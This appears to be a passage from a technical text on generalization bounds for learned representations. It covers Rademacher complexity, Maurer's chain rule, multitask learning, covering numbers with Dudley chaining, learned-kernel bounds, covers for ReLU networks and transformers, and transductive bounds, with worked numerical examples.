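This bound does not depend on the number of weights. For $B = \Lambda = 1$ and 10,000 reviews, the complexity is at most 0.01, whereas counting the 32-bit settings of 1,000 weights gave a vacuous error margin of 1.05. But the theorem for the ramp loss contains $2B\Lambda/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, so its bound is also vacuous for a classifier that separates its training examples by a margin of only $\gamma = 0.01$. Limits on other norms make the bound depend on the number of features, but only weakly. If the absolute values of $d$ weights add up to at most $W$ and each feature is at most $X$ in size, Sonoda and colleagues obtain $WX\sqrt{2\ln(2d)/n}$ from the finite-class lemma.

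### A choice among K representations

Suppose that training may choose any of $K$ representations $\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_K$, fixed in advance, and put any linear head of norm at most $B$ on top. All feature vectors have length at most $\Lambda$. The composed class contains the functions $x\mapsto\langle w,\varphi_k(x)\rangle$ for all allowed $w$ and $k$, and the supremum over $w$ works as before:

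$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_S = \frac Bn\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\max_{k\le K} M_k\Big],\qquad M_k = \Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\varphi_k(x_i)\Big\|.$$

Each $M_k$ has a mean of at most $\Lambda\sqrt n$. It is a function of $n$ independent signs, and flipping one of them changes it by at most $2\Lambda$. McDiarmid's inequality then says that $M_k$ exceeds its mean by $t$ with probability at most $e^{-t^2/(2n\Lambda^2)}$. The argument behind the finite-class lemma works for any variables with tails of this kind, and it shows that the largest of the $K$ deviations averages at most $\Lambda\sqrt{2n\ln K}$. Adding the two parts gives

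$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_S \le \frac{B\Lambda\,\big(1+\sqrt{2\ln K}\big)}{\sqrt n}.$$

The first part is the complexity of one representation, and the second is the increase from choosing among $K$. With $B=\Lambda=1$, $n = 10{,}000$ and a million representations, $\sqrt{2\ln K}$ is 5.26 and the complexity is at most 0.063, compared with 0.01 for one fixed representation. The bound is the same for every sample, so it also bounds the expected complexity, and the smaller confidence term of 0.012 applies. With a ramp loss of $\gamma = 1$, the margin is 0.137 for a million representations and 0.032 for one.

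The maximum over $k$ is needed even though the signs are independent of the learned representation $\varphi_S$. Treating $\varphi_S$ as fixed gives 0.032, but this calculation is invalid because exchanging $z_i$ with its ghost would have changed $\varphi_S$. Feature selection shows how large the error can be. The selected feature and its fixed head form a class of one predictor, which has complexity 0, yet the gap is 0.19 on average. Taking the supremum over every feature that selection could have returned recovers the 0.19. In general, the supremum uses the representation that best fits the random signs, and no training procedure can fit the accidents of a sample more closely than that.

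For a finite list, the union bound is again tighter. Applying the theorem to each representation separately, with a failure probability of $\delta/K$, gives a margin of $0.02 + 0.029 = 0.049$, about a third of 0.137. The difference grows when $\gamma$ is small, because the contraction lemma divides the $\ln K$ term by $\gamma$ and the union bound does not.

The $\ln K$ term can also shrink if the features point in many directions. *An Inequality with Applications to Structured Sparsity and Multitask Dictionary Learning* (Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, 2014) bounds the complexity of a union of $K$ classes by the complexity of the worst class plus a multiple of $\sqrt{\ln K/n}$. The multiplier is the largest root-mean-square output of any function in the union on the sample. For linear heads this is $B\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the largest average squared feature along any one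 direction in any of the representations. The constant is 4 instead of $\sqrt2$, so the result is better only when $\lambda$ is below $\Lambda^2/8$. If every representation spreads its features evenly over 100 directions, the complexity for a million representations falls from 0.063 to 0.025. Real data may need preparation first. In raw images of handwritten digits, Maurer and colleagues found that one direction accounted for about 95% of the total squared length, but less than 10% after they subtracted the mean image.

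The list has to cover every possible outcome of training, so $K$ can be very large. An adapter with 1,000 trainable 32-bit numbers has $2^{32{,}000}$ settings, and the formula gives a complexity of 2.1 with $B=\Lambda=1$. Most of those settings are nearly identical, but $\ln K$ depends only on how many there are.

### Infinite families and the chain rule

Covering numbers deal with infinite families by grouping similar members, and a formula called the entropy integral converts them into a bound on the Rademacher complexity. Another method splits the complexity of the composed class into a part for the representations and a part for the heads. It uses the Gaussian average, in which independent standard normal variables $g_i$ replace the signs. For a set $Y$ of vectors,

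$$G(Y) = \mathbb E\sup_{y\in Y}\langle g,y\rangle.$$

The average over signs is at most $\sqrt{\pi/2}\approx1.25$ times $G(Y)$, so a bound on the Gaussian average is enough.

Let $Y$ contain, for each representation in the family, one long vector made of the features of all $n$ inputs. If the head were a single fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ (its output changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in its input), the Gaussian average of the outputs would be at most $L\,G(Y)$. Training chooses the head after seeing the features, however, so the bound has to allow for a whole class $F$ of heads. Maurer (2014), in *A chain rule for the expected suprema of Gaussian processes*, proved a bound in which $y_0$ may be any fixed member of $Y$:

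$$G(F(Y)) \le C_1\,G(Y)\,L(F) + C_2\,R(F)\,D(Y) + G(F(y_0)).$$

$L(F)$ is the largest Lipschitz constant among the heads, and $D(Y)$ is the greatest distance between two members of $Y$. For any two distinct members of $Y$, each head has a quotient: the difference between its outputs on the two members, divided by the distance between them. $R(F)$ is the largest Gaussian average of these quotients over all heads, among all such pairs. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are universal constants.

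The first term contains the richness of the representations, and the heads affect it only through their Lipschitz constant. The other two terms contain the richness of the heads, and the representations affect them only through their diameter and the choice of $y_0$. For linear heads of norm at most $B$ on features of length at most $\Lambda$, both $L(F)$ and $R(F)$ are at most $B$, $D(Y)$ is at most $2\Lambda\sqrt n$, and the last term is at most $B\Lambda\sqrt n$. Dividing by $n$ gives

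$$\frac{G(F(Y))}{n} \le C_1B\,\frac{G(Y)}n + (2C_2+1)\frac{B\Lambda}{\sqrt n}.$$

The second part is a constant times the complexity for one fixed representation. The first part replaces the $\ln K$ term and is finite for many infinite families. In Maurer's example of a two-layer kernel machine, which computes $m$ learned features and feeds them to a second nonlinear layer, the first part grows like $\sqrt{m/n}$.

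The rule shows how a bound shrinks with $n$ and grows with the width of the features, but it does not yield usable numbers. Maurer's proof uses a theorem of Michel Talagrand's about Gaussian processes and accumulates the theorem's constants, which Maurer calls "prohibitive for any useful quantitative prediction". In a network with several layers, $C_1$ and the Lipschitz constants also multiply from layer to layer.

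A Gaussian average can exceed the average over random signs by a factor that grows with the logarithm of $n$, so a bound on the random-sign average that uses $G(Y)$ may be looser by that factor. *A Chain Rule for the Expected Suprema of Bernoulli Processes* (2023) extends Maurer's rule to random signs directly. *A Gaussian Chain Rule Proof of the Banach Space Hanson Wright Bound* (2026) applies Maurer's original rule to a family of matrices acting on a set that contains zero, where the last term disappears because every matrix maps zero to zero.

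### Sharing a representation among many tasks

The cost of the representation falls if many tasks use the same one. Suppose there are $T$ tasks, each with its own $n$ examples and its own linear head, and all of them share one of the $K$ representations. The derivation for a single task carries over, with $nT$ signs in place of $n$, and the complexity of the average loss over tasks is at most

$$\frac{B\Lambda}{\sqrt n} + B\Lambda\sqrt{\frac{2\ln K}{nT}}.$$

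For one task this is 0.063, as before. With 100 tasks of 10,000 examples each, it is 0.015, because the 0.053 for the choice of representation shrinks tenfold. The 0.01 for the heads stays the same, since only a task's own examples help determine its head.

Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, prove the general version, for infinite families and heads that need not be linear. They consider a learner that minimizes the average training loss over the shared representation and all the heads together. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its average risk exceeds the best achievable within the class by at most

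$$c_1L\,\frac{G(Y)}{nT} + c_2Q\,\frac{\sup_{y\in Y}\|y\|}{n\sqrt T} + \sqrt{\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{nT}}.$$

Here $Y$ contains the features of all $nT$ inputs, $L$ is the largest Lipschitz constant of a head, $Q$ is the analogue of $R(F)$ for one task's heads, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are universal constants. For many families $G(Y)$ grows like $\sqrt{nT}$, so the first term, which comes from learning the representation, falls like $1/\sqrt{nT}$. The second term, which comes from learning the heads, typically falls like $1/\sqrt n$ and does not shrink with more tasks.

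Kausthubh and Bharadwaj (2025), in *Generalisation in Multi-Task Offline Q-Learning*, study agents that learn the value of actions from recorded data. They describe the agents' error as falling like $1/\sqrt{nT}$, but in their bound for finite classes only the representation's share falls at that rate. The bound contains $\ln(|\Phi|\,|\Psi|^T)/(nT)$, where $\Phi$ is the set of representations and $\Psi$ the set of heads. This equals $\ln|\Phi|/(nT) + \ln|\Psi|/n$, so the heads' share does not shrink as $T$ grows.

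When the representation projects inputs onto an unknown subspace, the benefit of sharing it across tasks depends on the data. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions and all the tasks depend on the same $m$ directions. As the number of tasks grows, the bound of Maurer and colleagues approaches a constant multiple of $B\sqrt{m/(dn)}$, whereas the standard bound for learning each task separately is of order $B/\sqrt n$. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $m = 10$, the ratio is one tenth, up to constants. For the heads to fit the data, $B$ has to grow like $\sqrt d$, which cancels the factor $1/\sqrt d$ in the shared bound, so high dimension is not an advantage in itself. If the data occupy only about $m$ dimensions, sharing a representation gives no benefit.

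Comparing two upper bounds does not prove that one method is better, so Maurer and colleagues also use a lower bound. Each task is to tell which side of a plane through the origin an input lies on. Any method that learns each task separately and does not favour particular coordinate axes has an error close to $1/\pi\approx0.32$ when $n$ is much smaller than $d$. The guaranteed error of shared learning falls below this value once $T$ is large enough. With 100,000 dimensions, two shared directions and 10,000 examples per task, that takes hundreds of millions of tasks or more. The bound proves that an advantage exists in principle but gives little indication of how many tasks are needed in practice. Maurer and colleagues report that simulations with such tasks agree well with the theory.

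Using a learned representation on a new task is harder than using it on the tasks it was learned from. Maurer and colleagues assume that the tasks are drawn independently from a common source, called an environment. The term in the bound for learning the representation then shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ instead of $1/\sqrt{nT}$, because each task is a single draw from the environment. If every task consisted of one input and its label, repeated $n$ times, additional examples would add no information. With 100 tasks and 95% confidence, the confidence term alone is 0.59, however many examples each task has.

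Denevi, Ciliberto and colleagues obtain the same two rates, $1/\sqrt n$ and $1/\sqrt T$, for tasks that arrive one at a time in *Incremental Learning-to-Learn with Statistical Guarantees* (2018). Their algorithm fits each task by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights), updates a linear representation, and then discards the task's data. The guarantee still requires the tasks to be independent draws from the same environment. If each task influenced the next, the proof would fail at the same step as it does for dependent examples.

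## Covering numbers over representations and heads together

Counting every setting of the adapter with 1,000 trainable numbers gave a vacuous bound, because most settings are near-duplicates. A covering number counts each group of near-duplicates once.

### Distance on the sample and distance everywhere

An $\varepsilon$-cover of a function class $\mathcal F$ is a set of functions such that every member of $\mathcal F$ is within distance $\varepsilon$ of at least one of them. The covering number $\mathcal N(\mathcal F,\varepsilon)$ is the size of the smallest $\varepsilon$-cover. Some definitions also require the functions in the cover to belong to $\mathcal F$, but this changes little, because replacing each outside function with a nearby member of $\mathcal F$ gives a $2\varepsilon$-cover that is no larger.

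The choice of distance matters much more. The uniform distance between two functions is their largest difference over all possible inputs, $\|f-f'\|_\infty = \sup_x|f(x)-f'(x)|$. A sample-based distance looks only at the $n$ inputs in the sample. It may be the largest difference on them or the root-mean-square difference

$$d_S(f,f') = \Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i)-f'(x_i)\big)^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

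A sample-based distance never exceeds the uniform one, so sample-based covers need never be larger than uniform covers and can be far smaller. For example, a threshold classifier outputs 1 when a number between 0 and 1 exceeds a threshold $t$, and 0 otherwise. Any two different thresholds disagree on some input, so their uniform distance is 1, and no finite uniform cover exists for $\varepsilon$ below 1/2. On a sample of $n$ numbers, the thresholds produce at most $n+1$ different output patterns, so a sample-based cover needs at most $n+1$ classifiers.

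### A cover and a union bound

Suppose that the loss class has a uniform ε-cover $f_1,\dots,f_N$ with values between 0 and 1, chosen before the data arrive. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound apply to these $N$ functions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, none of them has an expected value that exceeds its sample average by more than $\sqrt{(\ln N+\ln(1/\delta))/(2n)}$. The loss of any predictor $h$ differs from some $f_j$ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every example. Replacing $h$ with $f_j$ therefore costs at most $\varepsilon$ in the risk and at most $\varepsilon$ in the empirical risk, and every $h$ in the class satisfies

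$$R(h)\le\hat R_S(h)+2\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A finer cover reduces the approximation error $2\varepsilon$ and increases $\ln N$.

To use the bound, we need the size $N$ of the smallest cover. Suppose the predictors have $d$ parameters in a ball of radius 1, and we place as many points in the ball as possible with every two more than $\varepsilon$ apart. Every point of the ball then lies within $\varepsilon$ of a placed point, since otherwise we could add it. Balls of radius $\varepsilon/2$ around the placed points do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius $1+\varepsilon/2$. Volume grows as the $d$-th power of the radius, so the number of placed points is at most $(1+2/\varepsilon)^d$, which is at most $(3/\varepsilon)^d$ for $\varepsilon\le1$. Comparing volumes also shows that every cover needs at least $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ points, so the factor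 $d$ in $\ln N$ is unavoidable.

Now let $d$ be 1,000 and let the loss be 1-Lipschitz in the parameters, so that moving them a distance $\varepsilon$ changes the loss on any example by at most $\varepsilon$. With a million examples, $\varepsilon=0.001$ and 95% confidence, $\ln N$ is at most $1{,}000\ln3{,}000\approx8{,}006$, and the margin is

$$0.002+\sqrt{\frac{8{,}006+3}{2{,}000{,}000}}\approx0.065.$$

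Counting the 32-bit settings gives 0.105. The choice of $\varepsilon$ hardly matters here: the margin is 0.067 for $\varepsilon=0.005$ and 0.072 for $\varepsilon=0.0001$.

With ten million parameters the same formula gives 6.3, which is vacuous. Changing $\varepsilon$ does not help, because a margin below 1 requires $\varepsilon<1/2$, and the square root alone is 3.0 at $\varepsilon=1/2$ and grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. For $\varepsilon=0.001$ and a million examples, the bound becomes vacuous at about 250,000 parameters.

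### Summing over scales

The one-scale bound treats the functions in a fine cover as unrelated, although many differ very little from a neighbour. Richard Dudley's chaining method uses covers at many scales and weights the contribution of each step between scales by its length.

Subtract 1/2 from all losses, which does not change the Rademacher complexity, so that the zero function is within $\varepsilon_0=1/2$ of every member. Let $\varepsilon_j=\varepsilon_0/2^j$, take a smallest cover at each of these scales, and let $f_j$ be the function in the $j$-th cover that is nearest to $f$. Then

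$$f=f_0+\sum_{j=1}^m(f_j-f_{j-1})+(f-f_m).$$

The step $f_j-f_{j-1}$ has length at most $\varepsilon_j+\varepsilon_{j-1}=3\varepsilon_j$, and there are at most $\mathcal N(\varepsilon_j)^2$ different steps at level $j$. By the finite-class lemma, they contribute at most $6\varepsilon_j\sqrt{\ln\mathcal N(\varepsilon_j)/n}$ to the complexity. Adding up the levels gives Dudley's entropy integral:

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal F)\le\inf_{\alpha>0}\Big\{4\alpha+\frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_\alpha^{1/2}\sqrt{\ln\mathcal N(\mathcal F,\varepsilon,d_S)}\,d\varepsilon\Big\}.$$

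The *Note on Refined Dudley Integral Covering Number Bound* refines Dudley's integral by starting it at $\alpha$ instead of zero, which helps when a class is so rich that the integral from zero is infinite.

For $d$ parameters, the integral from zero converges to about $0.82\sqrt d$, so the complexity is at most $9.9\sqrt{d/n}$. Chaining removes the one-scale bound's additional factor of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$, which grows with the sample because the best $\varepsilon$ shrinks. *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2026) traces the same improvement for binary classifiers. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way. The classical ghost-sample argument needs on the order of $d\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ examples for a gap of $\varepsilon$, and chaining reduces this to the order of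 $d/\varepsilon^2$.

For real-valued functions, the analogue of the VC dimension depends on a scale $\gamma$. This dimension, $d$, is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can go above or below chosen thresholds by at least $\gamma/2$ in every combination. Earlier proofs either achieved an error of $\gamma+\varepsilon$ with extra logarithmic factors in the sample size, or used $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples but allowed an error of several times $\gamma$. Alon and colleagues proved that $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples suffice for an error of $\gamma+\varepsilon$, by aligning the covers so that successive approximations move closer together.

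The one-scale bound is tighter in small cases because its constants are smaller. For 1,000 parameters and a million examples, Dudley's integral bounds the gap by 0.63, about ten times the one-scale bound of 0.065 above. Dudley's integral would give the smaller bound only if $\ln(3/\varepsilon)$ reached about 780, which never happens in practice.

For richer classes, Dudley's integral gives a bound that falls faster with $n$. For Lipschitz functions of one variable, $\ln\mathcal N$ grows like $1/\varepsilon$. If it equals $1/\varepsilon$, the best one-scale bound falls like $n^{-1/3}$ and Dudley's bound falls like $n^{-1/2}$. At a million examples the one-scale bound is still smaller, 0.019 compared with 0.034, but Dudley's bound is smaller beyond about 33 million examples.

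### The costs of representation and head add

Let $\Phi$ be a family of representations and $G$ a family of $L$-Lipschitz heads. Take an $\varepsilon_1$-cover of $\Phi$ whose elements belong to $\Phi$. For each representation in this cover, take a separate $\varepsilon_2$-cover of the heads on its features.

Given any predictor $g(\varphi(x))$, choose the nearest representation $\varphi_j$ in the cover, and then the head $g_k$ that is nearest to $g$ on the features of $\varphi_j$. By the triangle inequality,

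$$|g(\varphi(x))-g_k(\varphi_j(x))|\le|g(\varphi(x))-g(\varphi_j(x))|+|g(\varphi_j(x))-g_k(\varphi_j(x))|\le L\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2.$$

The pairs $(\varphi_j,g_k)$ therefore cover the composed class. Their number is at most the number of representations in the first cover times the size of the largest head cover. In logarithms,

$$\ln\mathcal N(G\circ\Phi,\,L\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2)\le\ln\mathcal N(\Phi,\varepsilon_1)+\sup_{\varphi\in\Phi}\ln\mathcal N(G\circ\varphi,\varepsilon_2).$$

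This rule serves the same purpose as Maurer's chain rule for Gaussian averages but has no unspecified universal constants. With uniform distances, the whole cover is fixed before the data are drawn, so the resulting bound also holds for a sample-dependent $\varphi_S$.

To apply the rule to the adapter, suppose that its 1,000 numbers lie in a unit ball and that moving them by $\varepsilon$ moves every feature vector by at most $\varepsilon$. The feature vectors have length at most 1, and the head has 100 weights, norm at most 1 and a ramp loss with $\gamma=1$. With $\varepsilon_1=\varepsilon_2=0.01$, the logarithm of the covering number is at most $1{,}100\ln300\approx6{,}274$, and the margin for 10,000 reviews is $0.04+0.56=0.60$, which is no longer vacuous but still poor. Training the adapter on half the reviews and the head on the other half gives a margin of 0.26, because the covering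 number then only has to account for the head, which has a tenth as many numbers as the adapter.

A small $\gamma$ weakens this bound much less than it weakens the Rademacher bound. Reducing $\gamma$ from 1 to 0.1 means covering the scores ten times more finely, which raises the margin from 0.60 to 0.70. In the Rademacher bound, the contraction lemma would multiply the complexity term by ten for the same reduction.

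### Choosing a kernel

Learned kernels were an early test of how the complexity of the representation and the complexity of the head combine. A kernel $K(x,x')$ is the inner product of the feature vectors of $x$ and $x'$, so choosing a kernel means choosing a representation. A support vector machine trains a linear head of norm at most 1 on these features and tries to put every training example on the correct side of the boundary, at a distance of at least $\gamma$. If feature vectors have length at most 1, training with a fixed kernel needs on the order of $1/\gamma^2$ examples. Lanckriet and colleagues showed in 2004 that on the order of $k/\gamma^2$ examples suffice when training also chooses a weighted average of $k$ base kernels.

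Srebro and Ben-David (2006), in *Learning Bounds for Support Vector Machines with Learned Kernels*, replace the product with a sum. They cover the family of kernels, then cover the heads for each kernel in the cover. The proof has to show that kernels with close values have close predictors. If two kernels differ by at most $D$ on every pair of sample inputs, then each predictor of one kernel has a counterpart for the other whose scores differ from its own by at most $\sqrt{nD}$ on the sample. To keep this difference within $\varepsilon/2$, the cover of kernels needs precision $\varepsilon^2/(4n)$.

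The cover can be this fine because the logarithm of the number of kernels in it is only about the family's pseudodimension (a measure of its degrees of freedom) times a logarithm of $n/\varepsilon$. The pseudodimension is at most $k$ for combinations of $k$ base kernels, and at most $\ell(\ell+1)/2$ for Gaussian kernels on $\ell$ input variables with a learned covariance matrix. For combinations of $k$ base kernels, the number of examples needed is then of order $k+1/\gamma^2$, up to logarithmic factors.

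In *Generalization Bounds for Learning Kernels*, Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2010) again derived a product, but with $\ln k$ in place of $k$. They bound the Rademacher complexity of all predictors that use a weighted average of the $k$ kernels by about $\sqrt{2.84\,\lceil\ln k\rceil/n}$. The table compares the three rates for $\gamma=0.2$, omitting constants and, for the additive bound, further logarithms.

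| Base kernels | $k/\gamma^2$ | $k+1/\gamma^2$ (Srebro and Ben-David) | $(\ln k)/\gamma^2$ (Cortes and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 250 | 35 | 58 |
| 1,000 | 25,000 | 1,025 | 173 |
| 100,000 | 2,500,000 | 100,025 | 288 |

The additive rate never falls below $1/\gamma^2$, so it can beat the logarithmic rate by at most a factor of $\ln k$, and it is much worse when there are many kernels. The constants widen the difference. Cortes and colleagues calculated that for $\gamma=0.2$ the additive bound exceeds 1 for samples of up to 15 million examples. With only ten kernels, the cause is the margin term, in which a factor of 256 and two logarithms multiply $1/\gamma^2$. Their own bound gives a margin of 0.05 for 1,000 kernels, a million examples and 99% confidence.

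The additive bound does cover more families, including combinations with negative weights and Gaussian kernels with a learned covariance.

The $\ln k$ cannot be removed. Suppose each base kernel reads a single coordinate of a string of $k$ signs. The class then contains every rule that copies one coordinate, and these rules produce every possible labelling of some set of about $\log_2 k$ inputs. This is the earlier example of a feature selector with random bits, restated with kernels. Cortes and colleagues trained classifiers on 36,000 handwritten digits with between 200 and 800 kernels, one for each input feature, and the test error varied with the number of kernels much as their bound predicts.

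A bound that adds $\ln k$ to $1/\gamma^2$ would be better still. Hussain and Shawe-Taylor published one in 2011, but a reviewer found an error in its proof. The proof applied the ramp loss after mixing the kernels' predictors, but bounded the complexity as if the loss came before the mixing. *A Note on Improved Loss Bounds for Multiple Kernel Learning* (Hussain, Shawe-Taylor and Marchand, 2011) corrected the proof, and in the corrected bound $1/\gamma$ multiplies the $\ln k$ term.

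In 2006, Srebro and Ben-David had already traced the product to the contraction step. They suggested that clipping the scores to the interval from $-\gamma$ to $\gamma$ before measuring the complexity might restore the sum, but did not prove it.

### Covers for neural networks

A deep network is a composition of layers, so the additive rule applies layer by layer. An error in the first layer can grow by a factor of up to the product of all later layers' Lipschitz constants, so each layer needs a correspondingly finer cover. For networks with bounded weights, this gives a covering number of the form $(C/\varepsilon)^S$, where $S$ is the number of parameters and $C$ includes the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants.

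Different parameters can give the same network, so this count is too high. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit outputs the larger of zero and a weighted sum of its inputs. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and its bias by 2 and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged, and so does reordering the units within a layer. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, use both symmetries. For a fully connected network with $H$ hidden units and $G$ possible reorderings, they prove

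$$\mathcal N(\mathcal F,\varepsilon,\|\cdot\|_\infty)\le\frac1G\Big(\frac C\varepsilon\Big)^{S-H}.$$

The rescaling removes one parameter per hidden unit. A lower bound with the same exponent shows that $S-H$ is the right count for any fixed architecture. There is provably no third kind of sufficiently smooth transformation of the parameters that leaves every network's output unchanged. In a numerical check on a network with 2,817 parameters and 112 hidden units, changing the parameters could move the output in exactly $S-H = 2{,}705$ independent directions.

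The improvement is substantial for small networks. A network with one input, one hidden layer of 128 units, and weights and inputs of size at most 1 has 385 parameters. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, the formula without symmetries bounds $\ln\mathcal N$ by about 5,665, and using both symmetries lowers the bound to about 3,285. With a million examples and a loss that is 1-Lipschitz in the output, the one-scale margin falls from 0.073 to 0.061.

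Deng and colleagues point out that wide networks gain almost nothing from rescaling, because it removes only one parameter per unit and each unit has many weights. With ten hidden layers of 1,000 units, $S$ is about ten million and $H$ is 10,000, or 0.1% of $S$. The constant $C$ is also large, since it contains the product of all the layer widths. For this network, with 1,000 inputs and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the formula gives $\ln\mathcal N$ of about 96 per parameter, compared with 22 from counting 32-bit settings. Both bounds are vacuous for a million examples.

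Covers can also depend on the size of the weights instead of their number. Suppose that the absolute values of $d$ weights add up to at most 1. The weight vector is then a weighted average of signed coordinate vectors and possibly the zero vector. If we draw $m$ of these vectors at random, with probabilities equal to their weights in this average, some draw has an average within $1/\sqrt m$ of the weight vector. There are at most $(2d+1)^m$ draws, so $\ln\mathcal N$ is at most about $\ln(2d+1)/\varepsilon^2$. For a linear predictor with ten million such weights, inputs of length at most 1 and a million examples, the best one-scale margin is 0.15, compared with 6.3 from counting parameters. Such a bound helps only if training finds weights that small.

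*Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Trauger and Tewari, 2023) applies this idea to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer layer multiplies each item in a sequence by weight matrices and forms weighted averages over the sequence. An earlier norm-based bound grew with the logarithm of the sequence length, although a longer input adds no parameters. Trauger and Tewari removed this dependence for inputs whose $d$ entries have absolute values with a bounded sum. Every such input is a combination of $d$ scaled coordinate vectors, so a cover of the map $x\mapsto Wx$ that is accurate on those vectors is also accurate on any number of inputs.

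Their bound for a single layer falls like $(\ln n)/\sqrt n$. The logarithm appears because $\ln\mathcal N$ grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, so every scale in Dudley's integral contributes equally. *On Generalization Error Bounds for Transformers* (Truong, 2024) obtains $1/\sqrt n$ by using the norm-based cover at coarse scales and a parameter-counting cover at fine scales, where the parameter-counting cover is smaller. Roughly, this replaces the logarithm of $n$ with a logarithm of the number of free parameters, so it helps only when there are more examples than parameters.

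Truong's covers also account for rank. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 8 has 15,936 free parameters instead of a million, which matters for low-rank adapters.

### Choosing between the two tools

Dudley's integral turns sample-based covers at all scales into a bound on Rademacher complexity, but this bound can be much looser than one calculated directly. For linear heads of norm 1 on features of length at most 1, the direct calculation gives a complexity of at most 0.01 for 10,000 reviews. Even if $\ln\mathcal N$ were only $1/\varepsilon^2$, Dudley's formula would give 0.54, because it bounds each scale separately and adds up the results, while the direct calculation finds the best weight vector in a single step. Covers do better when the class is a composition with few parameters, or when the margin $\gamma$ is small and the bound should depend on it only logarithmically.

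The one-scale proof with a uniform cover extends to dependent data because it uses no ghost sample and exchanges no examples. It needs a list of functions fixed in advance and a bound on how far each function's sample average is from its expected value. The approximation step holds for every sample and every distribution. For a dependent sequence, we can therefore replace Hoeffding's inequality with any inequality that is valid for a single fixed function under that dependence, and leave the rest of the proof unchanged. For example, if a million reviews consist of 100,000 independent reviews repeated ten times each, the margin for the class with 1,000 parameters grows from 0.065 to 0.20.

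This argument fails for a cover built on the sample. The functions in that cover depend on the data, so there is no fixed set over which to take the union bound. Two predictors that agree on the sample may also differ elsewhere, so closeness on the sample does not directly imply similar risk. The usual repair builds the cover on the real and ghost samples together, which is why the additive kernel bound uses a covering number for $2n$ inputs. It then exchanges real examples with ghost ones, a step that requires independence.

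Deng and colleagues make a related point about sequences whose dependence fades with distance. Uniform laws for such sequences often use brackets, pairs of functions that enclose a member of the class from below and above at every input. A uniform cover, unlike an ordinary sample-based one, supplies brackets directly, because every function within $\varepsilon$ of $f_j$ lies between $f_j-\varepsilon$ and $f_j+\varepsilon$. This bound at every input also makes uniform covers useful when new data come from a different distribution, or when an adversary may alter each input slightly.

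Uniform covers are larger, however, and sometimes infinite. Threshold classifiers have no finite uniform cover at small $\varepsilon$. Neither do linear heads of bounded norm on infinitely many features, such as those of a Gaussian kernel, if the feature vectors may be any vectors of length at most 1. With $d$ features the uniform cover is finite, but the logarithm of its size grows in proportion to $d$. Stronger restrictions on the weights or the inputs can avoid this growth. Trauger and Tewari's covers for $x\mapsto Wx$ are uniform because they are accurate on every allowed input, and in some versions the dimensions of $W$ enter only through a logarithm.

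## Hypothesis sets that depend on the training sample

A bound for the composed class holds no matter how training chose the representation, but it also covers representations that training on the given sample would never produce. Bounds for sample-dependent hypothesis sets try to exclude these. This is easiest when the representation is learned from the inputs alone, without the labels.

### Features computed from unlabelled inputs

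Suppose the makers of the review classifier have 20,000 reviews, and annotators have labelled 10,000 of them, chosen at random. The makers compute a representation from the text of all 20,000, train a head on the labelled half, and want to predict labels only for the other half. Learning theorists call this transductive learning. The theory treats the 20,000 reviews and their true labels as fixed, so the only randomness is in which reviews were labelled. A representation computed without labels does not depend on that choice, and neither does the set of heads on its features.

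El-Yaniv and Pechyony (2014), in *Transductive Rademacher Complexity and its Applications*, proved a Rademacher bound for this setting. Let there be $n$ labelled and $u$ unlabelled examples, and describe each predictor by the vector $v$ of its $n+u$ scores. Let $\sigma_i$ be $+1$ with probability $p$, $-1$ with probability $p$, and 0 otherwise, where $p = nu/(n+u)^2$. The transductive Rademacher complexity of a set $V$ of such vectors is

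$$R_{n+u}(V) = \Big(\frac1n+\frac1u\Big)\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{v\in V}\sum_{i=1}^{n+u}\sigma_i v_i\Big].$$

The zeros come from the ghost sample, which here is a second random split of the same reviews. A review gets a sign if it changes sides between the two splits and a zero if it stays on the same side, because it then cancels out. When $n = u$, half of the reviews get a zero.

McDiarmid's inequality does not apply, because the reviews in one half determine those in the other, so El-Yaniv and Pechyony proved a version for random splits. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error rate of every predictor on the unlabelled examples is at most its average ramp loss on the labelled ones plus

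$$\frac{R_{n+u}(V)}{\gamma} + 5.05\Big(\frac1n+\frac1u\Big)\sqrt{\min(n,u)} + \sqrt{\frac12\Big(\frac1n+\frac1u\Big)\ln\frac1\delta},$$

up to a factor close to 1 in the last term. For linear heads of norm at most $B$ on features of length at most $\Lambda$, the calculation for a fixed representation carries over and gives $R_{n+u}(V) \le B\Lambda\sqrt{2(1/n+1/u)}$. With $B=\Lambda=\gamma=1$ and 10,000 reviews on each side, this is 0.02, exactly what the ordinary bound charges for a representation chosen in advance. Learning the features from every input, test inputs included, has added nothing.

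The other two terms are 0.101 and 0.017, so the total margin is 0.138, compared with 0.032 in the ordinary bound. The 0.101 is a by-product of the proof, which uses independent random signs. These signs produce splits of varying sizes, and the proof has to allow for the real split having fixed sizes. *Improved Generalization Bounds for Transductive Learning by Transductive Local Complexity* (2023) uses a different definition that places the random signs on the randomly drawn training or test set instead of on all the examples.

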